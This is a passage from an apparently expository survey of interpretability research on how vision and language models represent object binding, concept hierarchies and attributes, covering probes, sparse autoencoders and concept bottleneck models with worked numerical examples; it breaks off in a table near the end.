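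Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Let V be the set of prediction rules a reader may use. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average loss that any rule in V can reach:

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \min_{f \in V} \; \text{average of } -\log_2 f[x](y)$$

Here f[x](y) is the probability that rule f gives to the correct answer y after seeing x. Usable information is the improvement over the best prediction made without X:

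$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Their example is an encrypted message. For a reader with unlimited computing power, it contains as much information as the original, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes the information usable. The layers of a neural network can likewise make information about the contents of an image usable.

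A small example shows why the type of probe matters for binding. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, with all four pairs equally common. The square is red when the numbers are equal and blue when they differ. Each number is 1 for half of the red squares and half of the blue ones, so a linear probe can do no better than give the two colours even odds, and it gets 0 bits. A quadratic probe can multiply the numbers, and because the product is 1 for every red square and −1 for every blue one, it gets the full bit.

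Something similar may be true of the CLS token, since the quadratic probe found forty times as many bits beyond features as the linear one. Huang and colleagues also tested a quadratic probe with shared weights, in which all red objects used the same weights for colour and all squares the same weights for shape. It predicted almost as well, with a loss of 24.4 bits against 22.0 for the quadratic probe without shared weights. One would expect this if the token held something like the tensor method's products of colour and shape, though tallies of colours and shapes could also suit such a probe.

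Someone who examines only linear directions in a network may conclude that its features are ungrouped when a slightly stronger probe could recover the grouping. But a sufficiently powerful probe could find the objects in the raw pixels by itself, so its success would reveal nothing about what the network had done. Any figure for grouping therefore needs a description of the probe.

### Which patches belong together

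A network could also group its patches directly, by marking which ones show the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for such a mark in the vectors of individual patches. Using photographs in which people had outlined the objects, they trained probes to predict from two patch vectors, x and y, whether both patches lay on the same object.

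Their best probe was quadratic:

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^{\top} W y + b)$$

Here W is a learned table of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. The probe multiplies entries of one vector by entries of the other.

A linear probe can't reliably tell whether two patches belong to the same object, because it gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. If patches a and a′ come from one dog and b and b′ from another, the same-object pairs are (a, a′) and (b, b′), and two of the different-object pairs are (a, b) and (a′, b′). Each set of pairs uses every patch once, so both sets have the same total score. The probe therefore can't score both same-object pairs above a threshold and both different-object pairs below it.

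Most pairs of patches in a photograph come from different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. Li and colleagues compared several large vision transformers with this baseline, using the best layer of each.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | matching views of the same image | 90.2% | 17.6 points |
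| Supervised transformer | predicting ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 11.6 points |
| CLIP | matching images with text | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| Masked autoencoder (MAE) | reconstructing hidden parts of images | 76.3% | 3.7 points |

These networks have broadly the same design, so design alone can't explain the signal, and the training objective seems to matter a great deal. None of the objectives included object outlines. The results count against Greff and colleagues' view that existing networks cannot bind, at least for the narrower task of grouping patches. Researchers have also found signals in language models that link people and things to their attributes.

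The signal in DINOv2 is strongest about three quarters of the way through the network. Li and colleagues traced it through the layers using a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The early layers grouped patches that looked alike, the middle layers increasingly separated one car from another, and the later layers tended to group all the red cars together. In Chang's terms, the network moves from grouping by instance towards grouping by concept, so anyone who examines only the last layer may miss the grouping by instance.

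Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, studied how transformers produce the signal. They used pictures of two identical blobs, so that probes could not tell them apart by colour, shape or texture. Scrambling or rotating the patches broke up the blobs' outlines and usually made the probes less accurate. The probes still did far better than chance, so continuous outlines are only one cue, and nearness is probably another.

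Tartaglini and Lepori then looked at attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that pass information between patches. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, passed more information between neighbouring patches when an outline continued smoothly from one to the next. They replaced the outputs of the five heads most sensitive to this continuity with each head's average output. In many of the networks, this reduced the probes' accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. This is reasonable evidence that these heads help to produce the signal, though the pictures were artificial and it is still unknown how much outlines matter in photographs.

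### How far the signal reaches

Two patches from the same object are usually close together, so a probe can reach a high average accuracy even if it fails on distant pairs. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) tested this by measuring how the probe's output changes with the distance between two patches of one object. In DINOv3, for objects covering more than 64 patches, the average predicted probability that the two patches belong to the same object was 0.74 when they were less than three patch-widths apart. It fell to 0.60 at six to ten patch-widths and to 0.50 at 22 to 32. Smaller objects had almost the same curve, so the decline depends more on distance than on object size.

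The curve fits an exponential decline towards a floor:

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

Here d is the distance, c is the floor, and λ sets how quickly the probability falls. On COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, Singal estimated λ at about 5.5 patch-widths and c at about 0.43. With these values, the part of the probability above 0.43 shrinks by 63% for every 5.5 patch-widths. The decline appeared with three kinds of probe and in CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The estimate of λ changed with the probe and the way Singal sorted the distances, so the decline is better established than the exact value of λ.

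This has a large effect on big objects. The probe correctly matched 97.5% of pairs for objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% for those covering more than 64. A probe might therefore connect neighbouring windows of a long train but not its front and back.

The probes were also 12 to 13 points less accurate at telling apart two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than objects of different classes, such as a chair and a table. Some of this gap arises because chairs look alike, but simply comparing how similar the vectors were gave a gap of only about 5 to 6 points. The same-object signal therefore mixes information about instances with information about concepts. It doesn't separate parts from wholes either, since the probes grouped a handle with its mug as readily as they grouped two patches of the mug.

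Singal found that whether an object was partly hidden made no difference after allowing for object size, whereas Huang and colleagues found that hiding objects reduced binding information. But Singal tested pairs of patches on one object, while Huang and colleagues tested a summary of the whole image for combinations of features.

The cause of the decline is uncertain. In photographs, nearby patches belong to the same object more often than distant ones do, and patch vectors also contain information about position, so a probe could learn to treat distance itself as evidence that two patches belong to different objects. Singal controlled for distance in some evaluations but did not match the training pairs by distance. Singal also leaves several explanations open, including the statistics of object outlines. Some of the decline may come from what the probe learned about photographs in general,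 and training on same-object and different-object pairs at equal distances would help settle this.

### Information that the network may not use

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes, like any others, can't show whether the network uses the binding information they find.

Li and colleagues looked for evidence that DINOv2 uses information about which patches belong to the same object. In the middle layers, attention between two patches correlated only weakly with their same-object score (0.16 and 0.20 in the two reported examples). They also used their probe to isolate the part of each patch vector that seemed to contain this information, and shuffled these parts among the patches. Shuffling lowered a score for separating individual objects from 35.1 to 28.2 and raised DINO's own training loss from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing each patch's part with the average for its true object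 instead raised the separation score to 37.0.

These changes would be expected if the network relied on the signal. But the isolated part may also include other useful information, because a vector may not divide cleanly into a "feature" part and a "binding" part. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

CLIP is a clearer example of information that goes unused. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) paired each picture of two simple objects with a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. CLIP chose the caption whose vector was more similar to the picture's. It was right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and scored 51% and 50% on two sets of animal pictures.

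Koishigarina and colleagues then trained linear probes on the same CLIP image vectors to predict the colour of a named object, such as the cube. On combinations of colour and object that had not occurred in training, the probes were right 96% of the time. With eight possible colours, random guessing would be right about 12% of the time, but guessing between the two colours in the picture would be right about 50% of the time. For a stricter comparison, they therefore trained an encoder to recognise the colours but not which object had which. Probes on its image vectors reached 66%.

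The result is compatible with the linear probe's near-total failure on ColorShape, because these pictures contained only two objects, compared with 18 in ColorShape, and the encoder was CLIP rather than DINOv2. A linear probe may work well when there are few combinations to distinguish.

Koishigarina and colleagues also got CLIP to use more of this information without retraining either encoder. They trained a single linear map on the text vectors, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers, and CLIP became better at choosing the correct caption. Much of the information was already in the vectors, and CLIP failed because of how it compared them.

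## Concepts and their hierarchies

Binding concerns which properties occur together in one object. Concepts group objects across pictures, so a poodle in one photograph and a bulldog in another both count as dogs. Concepts also form hierarchies. For example, every dog is an animal.

Grandien and colleagues use an old definition of a concept as a label for a group of things that are alike in some way. One word can name several concepts; "pool", for example, names both a place to swim and a game played with cues. WordNet, a hand-built database of English, therefore lists synsets, which are sets of words that share one meaning. A class label, which is one of the possible answers listed in a dataset, often names a concept, but a network may predict the label from something that often appears with the concept, such as grass in photographs of cows.

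A cluster is a group of vectors that lie close together, but its members may have nothing in common that anyone would name. An algorithm can build a tree by repeatedly merging the closest clusters. Grandien and colleagues point out that the branching points of such a tree are only places where clusters merge, whereas every node of a concept hierarchy should be a meaningful kind.

### What people might store

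In the classical theory, a concept is a list of conditions that all its members meet and nothing else does. A bachelor, for instance, is an unmarried man. If one direction in a vector space measures "man" and another "married", the concept is the region above a threshold on the first and below a threshold on the second. Every point in the region is equally a member. The theory does not fit "game" well, because chess, football and solitaire share no condition that also excludes everything else. It also doesn't explain why people agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is one.

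Prototype theory can explain why people judge a robin to be a typical bird. It holds that people store a summary of the typical member of a category and judge other things by their similarity to it. When members are represented as vectors, the natural prototype is their mean, as in iCaRL, which chooses the class with the nearest mean. But a mean loses information about which attributes go together. People tend to think of small spoons as metal and large ones as wooden. Suppose each spoon is a vector whose first number is −1 for small and 1 for large, and whose second is −1 for metal and 1 for wood. The typical spoons are then (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and their mean is (0, 0). A small metal spoon and a small wooden one are both 1.41 from this mean, so their distance from the prototype doesn't show that the wooden one is unusual.

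Exemplar theory holds that people store individual cases and compare new things with all of them. One common formula adds up the similarities:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i} e^{-\lVert x - x_i \rVert}$$

With the two typical spoons as the stored cases, a small metal spoon scores 1.06 and a small wooden one 0.27. Exemplar theory has more trouble with concepts that people learn from a description. Someone who hears that an okapi is a striped relative of the giraffe has some concept of an okapi without any stored cases. The theory also allows people to store unusual cases, while Chang wanted exemplars to be typical.

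A linear probe with a cut-off is closest to the classical theory, because it divides the space at a sharp boundary. Fel and colleagues suggest that some features are regions around typical examples, which is closer to prototype theory. A system that handles "bachelor", "bird" and "spoon" equally well may need more than one kind of representation.

### "Is a", the basic level and penguins

The "is a" relation joins a concept to a more general one. A beagle is a dog and a dog is an animal, so a beagle is an animal. The relation holds in only one direction, since not every dog is a beagle. The set of beagles is a subset of the set of dogs.

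People don't treat all levels of such a hierarchy alike. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues asked people to list the attributes of things at different levels of generality. People listed few attributes for furniture, many more for chair, and hardly any more for kitchen chair than for chair. Rosch called the middle level, which people usually use to name things, the basic level. Chang's advice to train networks on concepts like dog and leave broader ones like animal to the graph roughly matches this finding. The basic level varies between people, however. A dog breeder, for example, may recognise an animal as a beagle as quickly as they recognise it as a dog.

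The main practical use of "is a" is attribute inheritance, which Chang wanted from his graph. Inheritance fails for exceptions such as penguins, which would inherit the attribute "flies" from "bird" even though they can't fly.

One remedy is to treat inherited attributes as defaults that a more specific entry overrides. The system gives "penguin" its own entry, "does not fly", which overrides the "flies" inherited from "bird". This rule gives no answer when something inherits contradictory defaults from two concepts and neither concept is more specific than the other. The textbook example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, and so by default a pacifist, but also a Republican, and so by default not a pacifist.

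The formal concepts described earlier avoid exceptions. Suppose a table lists sparrows with feathers and flight, and penguins with feathers and swimming. The concept that covers both has only one attribute, feathers. Flight appears lower down, in a concept that covers only sparrows. Everything a penguin inherits is true of it, but the general concept leaves out flight, which is among the first things people would say about birds.

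### Right angles between parent and child

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a way for vectors to represent "is a". They studied the last step of a language model, which gives each possible next word y, after a text x, a probability proportional to

$$e^{\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)}$$

Here λ(x) is the model's vector for the text x, and γ(y) is its vector for the word y. The word vectors were first shifted and rescaled to have an average of zero and the same spread in every direction.

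Park and colleagues then required the vector for a concept to change only that concept. Adding the "animal" vector to λ(x) should make animal words more likely without changing the balance between mammals and birds, or between cats and dogs. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, because if "dog" had a larger one than "cat", adding the vector would favour dogs. In this idealised form, the geometry is a version of the classical theory of concepts, in which no animal is a better example than another. They expect the dot products in a real model to scatter around the ideal value.

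The same requirement fixes the relation between a parent p and a child c:

$$p \cdot (c - p) = 0$$

A child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a component at right angles to it. For example, let animal be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0) and bird (2, 0, 1). Mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to animal. Bird minus mammal is (0, −1, 1), which is also at right angles to animal, so moving along the animal direction doesn't favour mammal or bird. Mammal and bird have a high cosine similarity, 0.8, because they share the animal component.

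Attributes with exceptions don't fit this geometry easily. Suppose the vector for bird were (1, 1), with one entry for being a bird and one for flight, and the vector for penguin were (1, 0). Penguin minus bird would be (0, −1), and its dot product with bird would be −1 instead of the required 0. So the bird vector must leave out flight, as the formal concept did.

Park and colleagues tested their account on Google's Gemma-2B, using 593 noun synsets from WordNet. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and scored the remaining words against it. As expected, these held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. The researchers also shifted the model's text vectors in the direction from plant to animal. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. Individual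 pairs still shifted, with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the separation holds only on average.

### Why right angles are weak evidence

Two posts on the forum LessWrong, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, disputed that these right angles reflect meaning. According to the second, the same patterns occur practically everywhere, even where they should not.

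The objection has force because right angles can arise from the estimation alone. Take six word vectors of length one, all at right angles to one another, so that nothing in them reflects meaning. Let the child be the average of the first three and the parent the average of all six. Then

$$p \cdot c = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad p \cdot p = 6 \times \tfrac{1}{36} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

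and p · (c − p) is exactly zero. The result depends only on the child's words being a subset of the parent's. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate than an average, but a similar thing happened when they shuffled the word vectors at random. Under shuffling, a "child" might be {dog, sandwich, running} and its "parent" those three words plus France, scientist and diamond.

Kiho Park agreed on the forum that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described a new one. The team estimated each concept from its own random 70% of the words, so that the child concept's sample no longer lay inside the parent's. The right angles then disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones, which is fairly good evidence that the geometry depends on what the words mean. But set inclusion alone produces right angles so readily that finding one without this control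 is very weak evidence.

A meaningful pattern can arise without a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found a similar structure in word2vec, a much simpler method that derives word vectors from how often words appear near each other. They first compared this co-occurrence with the number of steps, d, between two words in WordNet's hierarchy. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve 1.967e^(−1.235d) gives co-occurrence values of 0.57 for bird and animal, which are one step apart, 0.17 for bird and fish at two steps, and 0.01 for bird and tree at four.

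They proved from this decline alone that the main directions of variation among the word vectors must separate broad branches before narrow ones. The first direction mostly reflects depth in the tree, the next separates animals from plants, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in word2vec and a closely matching pattern in Gemma 2B.

The result makes hierarchical geometry less surprising and less informative. "Tennis" and "racket" also occur near each other, but a racket is not a kind of tennis. A method that relies on co-occurrence may therefore place topics and their parts in the same sort of tree as kinds and their sub-kinds.

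### Looking for a hierarchy in learned features

Park and colleagues began with WordNet's concepts and looked for their vectors. Grandien and colleagues instead asked whether the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find without labels form their own hierarchy. They set seven requirements for such a hierarchy and illustrated them with a parent feature for tennis and children such as tennis racket.

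| Requirement | What it means for "tennis" and "tennis racket" |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand each feature |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Tennis is more general than tennis racket |
| Sibling similarity | The children of tennis resemble one another |
| Activation implication | Tennis is active whenever tennis racket is |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, tennis is usually at least as strong |
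| Frequent refinement | When tennis is active, one of its children often is too |
| Conditional correlation | Tennis tends to be stronger when its strongest child is stronger |

The example shows that the seven requirements allow links other than "is a". A racket has strings and a handle but tennis has neither, so attributes don't pass along a link like the one between them. A graph could therefore meet all seven requirements and still be useless for inheriting attributes.

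A feature's generality can be measured by comparing the images that activate it. The more alike the images are, the more specific the feature is considered. On the hand-built hierarchy of ImageNet classes, this measure ordered parent and child correctly for 94% of pairs.

They compared six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 features, of which 64 could be active at once. Only H-SAE has a built-in tree. For the others, they drew a link from one feature to another if the first was active in at least 90% of the cases where the second was, weighting each case by how strongly the second was active. They used 500,000 images for this, then removed small isolated groups of features and any feature with too many children. The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP's image vectors.

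| SAE | How it encourages structure | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | It doesn't | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | Puts different pressure towards sparsity on separate groups of features | 974 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | Reconstructs the input from its first 96 features, then its first 288, and so on | 1,012 | 2 |
| ActMSAE | Reconstructs the input from the 64 strongest features, then the 128 strongest, and so on | 3,341 | 1,147 |
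| MP-SAE | Picks features one at a time, each to explain what the others left over | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | Fixes a tree of 361 parents with 16 children each | 6,137 | 0 |

MP-SAE has no hierarchy because similar features rarely activate together in it. The plain TopK SAE did surprisingly well, with about a third of its features entering the graph and parents that were mostly more general than their children. Ordinary training therefore produces some of the structure that Chang wanted to impose, but most of that structure is only two levels deep.

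ActMSAE was the only method to build hierarchies much deeper than two levels. The extra depth is less useful than it appears, because features became clearly more specific from the first level to the second but hardly at all below that. Many of the lower features may also be near-duplicates. For about 1,700 of them, a sibling was active in more than half of the images that activated either of the two.

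The ActMSAE graphs contain both sensible and odd families. One puts several kinds of bird under "birds" and divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also includes angels, probably because of their wings and feathers. Another puts swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which places very different pictures close together when they share a word. The SAE has learned one feature for the word "pool", where two separate concepts would be better. The 90% rule can't detect this mistake, because the parent is active on nearly all of the children's images.

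### A tree without meaning

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces H-SAE, the most direct attempt to build Park and colleagues' geometry into an SAE. H-SAE gives each general feature its own small SAE. If "dog" is active, its small SAE picks one refinement, and the reconstruction adds the two together, so "corgi" is "dog" plus "corgi, given dog". The small SAE doesn't run if "dog" is inactive, so a refinement can never be active without its general feature.

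In Grandien and colleagues' tests, the child features were hard to interpret. The images that activated a child feature were about as varied as random ones, and parent features were nearly always more specific than their children, although a hierarchy needs them to be more general. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

Muchane and colleagues had reported good results on text. They trained H-SAEs on a billion vectors from Gemma 2-2B and found that the design improved reconstruction and gave readable families of features, such as a "marriage" feature with children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Both sets of results may be right, since they come from different kinds and very different amounts of data. But a divorce is not a kind of marriage, so even the "marriage" family is a topic with subtopics. The tests on images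 show that a fixed tree can force features to activate in the right pattern without making them meaningful.

### Absorption

The most persistent obstacle to a hierarchy of SAE features is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. It happens because training favours few active features. Let "animal" be (1, 0) and "dog, given animal" be (0, 1), so that a picture of a dog is (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each needs both to be active, with a total strength of 2. An SAE with a single dog feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71) needs only that feature, with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstruct the picture perfectly, so training favours the second, which is sparser. The animal feature then stays off for dogs and in effect becomes "animal except dog". In a language model, a feature for women's names may similarly stay off for "Lily" if another feature detects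 that name.

Grandien and colleagues distinguish this hard form, in which the parent switches off, from a soft form, in which it only weakens. Suppose the animal feature has only one child, the dog feature, and five pictures of dogs activate the dog feature with strengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| | Strength of "animal" on the five pictures | Activation implication | Activation dominance | Conditional correlation |
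|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Hard absorption | 2, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 40% | 100% | −0.78 |
| Soft absorption | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 100% | 60% | −1 |

In soft absorption, "animal" is active on every dog, so checking only whether features are on or off doesn't reveal the problem. But "animal" activates more weakly as "dog" activates more strongly. The plain TopK SAE scored poorly on both dominance and correlation. Every type of SAE that produced a hierarchy had a substantial number of parents with negative correlations, including H-SAE, which rules out hard absorption by design. The 90% rule also hides the worst hard absorption in the other types, because a parent that is usually off when its child is on is never linked to it.

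A large enough SAE dictionary might separate general concepts from specific ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that a small SAE learns one feature for a whole family, such as animals. A medium-sized one would learn combinations like "animal and dog" and "animal and cat", and lose the general feature. A large one would recover "animal", "dog" and "cat" separately.

Strong pressure towards sparsity can also merge the children into one family item. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this pays, and uses "absorption" for this merging as well. Suppose an SAE pays a penalty λ for every active item, and k related features are active together, such as apple, banana and pear. Separate items cost kλ. A single "fruit" item costs λ, plus an error of α² for each child, where α is the size of what that child adds to the family direction. The single item is cheaper when

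$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three fruits and α = 0.5, this happens once λ exceeds 0.375.

Such calculations describe the best solution, which training may never reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features. In most settings, some of these features formed parent–child pairs. No SAE recovered the full set, and none merged a pair in the predicted way. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but most learned features pointed well away from any true feature. Doubling the dictionary raised the share of true features with a close match from 0.1% to only 3.6%. These SAEs used an older penalty that TopK methods avoid, so the result may not apply to TopK methods. It does show that an SAE can reconstruct its data well even when its features are wrong at every level of the hierarchy.

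### When "active together" is not enough

Most of these methods treat one feature as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule can link features with unrelated meanings. Under it, a feature that responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", became the parent of one that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was weakly active on those words too. Another feature had no clear meaning but was active on a fifth of all words, which made it a parent of most others.

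They add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect when the child is active, which gives a direction d\* for the child's concept, and then compute

$$\min(d^* \cdot d_c, \; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

where d_c and d_p are the SAE's own directions for child and parent. If d\* for "morning" is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the child's direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the parent's is (1, 0, 0), the two products are 0.96 and 0.8, and the score is 0.8. For a political feature whose concept lies along (0, 0, 1), the product with the time feature is zero, and so the score can be no higher than that.

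The Tree SAE, which the comparison above did not include, arranges its features in layers. It switches a child feature off when its parent is off, and trains the upper layers to reconstruct the input both alone and together with each layer below. During training, it also moves inactive children to more active parents. On OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 small, it found many more pairs that met both conditions than the other SAEs did, with about as little absorption as the best of them.

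That comparison somewhat favours the Tree SAE, because its training encourages the same condition that the test measures. Some of its pairs still fail the condition, and it has more features that never activate. Its rule requires the parent only to be active, not strongly active, so soft absorption could persist. But the second condition would catch errors like the political feature, and the shared direction it requires resembles the shared part in Park and colleagues' geometry.

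Sets of activating words can also mislead in a more formal setting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an attempt to build a concept lattice from SAE features, in which the words that activate two features at once form a narrower concept below both. The lattice recovered these sets of words exactly, but often not their meaning. For example, one set was described as "farming terms", but the best match for that description in the lattice was a feature for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

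### Matching a lattice to a network's layers

Researchers can also supply a hierarchy instead of finding one among learned features. *Learning Through Concepts* (Vemuri, 2026), a thesis summary presented at the AAAI conference, describes a method that uses formal concepts to decide what each part of a network should learn. The method teaches early layers the attributes that many classes share, then adds more specific ones in later layers. For the white stork, the network first learns "animal" and "vertebrate", then "webbed feet" and "long beak", and finally "white feathers".

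Vemuri and colleagues match levels of the lattice to layers by counting classes. They sort a layer's vectors into as many clusters as there are classes and count the different classes in each cluster, a number that falls from early layers to later ones. They also count the classes covered by the concepts at each level of the lattice. If the concepts at one level cover four classes on average, that level supervises the first block of layers whose clusters contain four or fewer.

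At each chosen point, the network predicts that level's attributes and a shortlist of classes. "Whiskers" and "fur" might narrow the choice to cat, dog, lion and tiger, and "domesticated" then leaves cat and dog. People can correct the network at several levels, and Vemuri recommends changing more general attributes when the mistake is more serious. Vemuri and colleagues report that correcting several levels works better than correcting a single layer, and that the resulting vectors are easier to interpret.

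The method avoids meaningless parents because people or language models name the attributes in advance, but it is limited by what the table contains. An attribute set counts as general if many classes in the dataset share it, so its generality depends on which classes are included. Adding fifty species of duck, for example, would make "webbed feet" more general. The lattice also represents only classes, not individual animals. Depth in a network does not always run from general to specific either. Li and colleagues found that DINOv2 separates individual objects before it groups them by kind.

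## Attributes as units of a representation

A concept lattice is built from a table of attributes, so someone has to decide what counts as an attribute. A concept identifies what kind of thing something is, while an attribute, such as brown or four-legged, describes what it is like.

A part is a thing with its own location and attributes. For example, one can point to a dog's tail, and the tail can be long or short. Adding "has" to any part gives an attribute of the whole, so "has a tail" is an attribute of the dog. Similarly, "apple" is a concept, and "contains apples" is an attribute of a picture. A relation such as "larger than" needs at least two things.

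### Large mice and small elephants

The attribute "large" is implicitly relational, because calling something large compares it with other things of its kind. A large mouse is therefore still a small animal. "Brown" involves no such comparison, so a brown mouse is also a brown animal.

A network can represent "large" as a direction, but only by combining an animal's size with its concept, meaning the kind of animal it is. Suppose a representation has one entry for the logarithm of an animal's weight in grams and one for each kind of animal. An average mouse weighs 20 grams (a logarithm of 1.3) and an average elephant 4 tonnes (6.6). A simple score for "large" is the animal's value minus the average for its kind. A 40-gram mouse scores 1.6 − 1.3 = 0.3, and a two-tonne elephant scores 6.3 − 6.6 = −0.3. A linear probe can compute this score by subtracting 1.3 when the mouse entry is on and 6.6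 when the elephant entry is on. Without the entries for kinds, it would rank every elephant above every mouse.

In practice, the dataset usually determines what an attribute such as "large" is relative to. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes a black bird with a black beak that a network might classify as a crow if its size is "medium" and as a raven if it is "large". This works only if "large" means large for a bird, because an average raven is not large for a raven.

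Many attributes also come in degrees. Networks often represent an attribute as a number between 0 and 1, but 0.6 for "brown" could mean that the animal is fairly brown or that it has an estimated 60% chance of being brown. Most of the models below use the number as a probability, so it is a poor measure of how brown the animal is.

Some relations work as attributes because everything they relate belongs to one thing. For example, a narrowed joint space concerns the distance between two bones, but doctors treat it as an attribute of the knee. "Next to a car" works less well as an attribute of a dog, because the car is not part of the dog. A workable definition of an attribute is a quality of one thing, which may involve that thing's own parts. If the quality can only be judged relative to a kind of thing, that kind must be stated.

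### The concept bottleneck model

The "concepts" in a concept bottleneck model are attributes. Researchers built such models to recognise faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea by turning one layer of a modern network into a list of attributes.

The model has two stages:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

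The first stage, g, takes an image x and predicts k attributes. The second, f, predicts the answer from those k predicted values alone. Training requires images labelled with both the correct attributes c and the correct answer y, but predicting the answer for a new image requires no labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages.

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the attributes from images, and f learns to predict the answer from the true attributes. The two stages meet only after training, when f starts to receive g's imperfect predictions.
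- **Sequential:** g trains first, and f then trains on g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
- **Joint:** both stages train together to minimise

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_j\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

The first term is the loss on the answer, and the sum is the loss on the attributes. The constant λ balances the two. With λ near zero, this is ordinary training with no pressure to predict the attributes, while a very large λ approaches sequential training.

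They tested the models on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays. Its ten attributes, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, were also graded. The second used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that wing colour becomes several attributes, such as "has red wings" and "has brown wings".

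The table gives the root mean square error for knees and the percentage of wrong predictions for birds. The ordinary network does not predict attributes, so its attribute errors come from linear probes.

| Training | Knee grade | Knee attributes | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
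| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. This may be because doctors use the same ten attributes to assign the grade. On the birds, every bottleneck model made more mistakes than the ordinary network. The probes were clearly worse than the bottlenecks at recovering attributes on both tasks, so ordinary training had not made these attributes easy to recover.

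In a further test, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds of each species onto one type of background for training, then changed the pairings for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Several species share each attribute, so the attributes had appeared against many backgrounds in training and were less tied to any one.

The X-ray labels describe individual knees, so in Chang's terms these attributes belong to instances. The bird attributes belong to concepts, here species, because Koh and colleagues labelled each species by majority vote to reduce errors. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph received it.

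*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species labels agree with the original labels for each photograph only about 82% of the time. Some birds hide their legs or tails, some differ from most of their species, and some original labels are wrong. A network that predicts 97% of the species labels correctly must therefore often predict attributes that the photograph doesn't show. It could do so by recognising the species and recalling its usual attributes, instead of inferring the species from the attributes as intended.

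### A prediction by hand, and a correction

Suppose a bottleneck model uses three attributes to distinguish three birds. Its second stage is linear, so it multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds the results.

| Species | Weight for black plumage | Weight for black beak | Weight for large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 2 | −1 |
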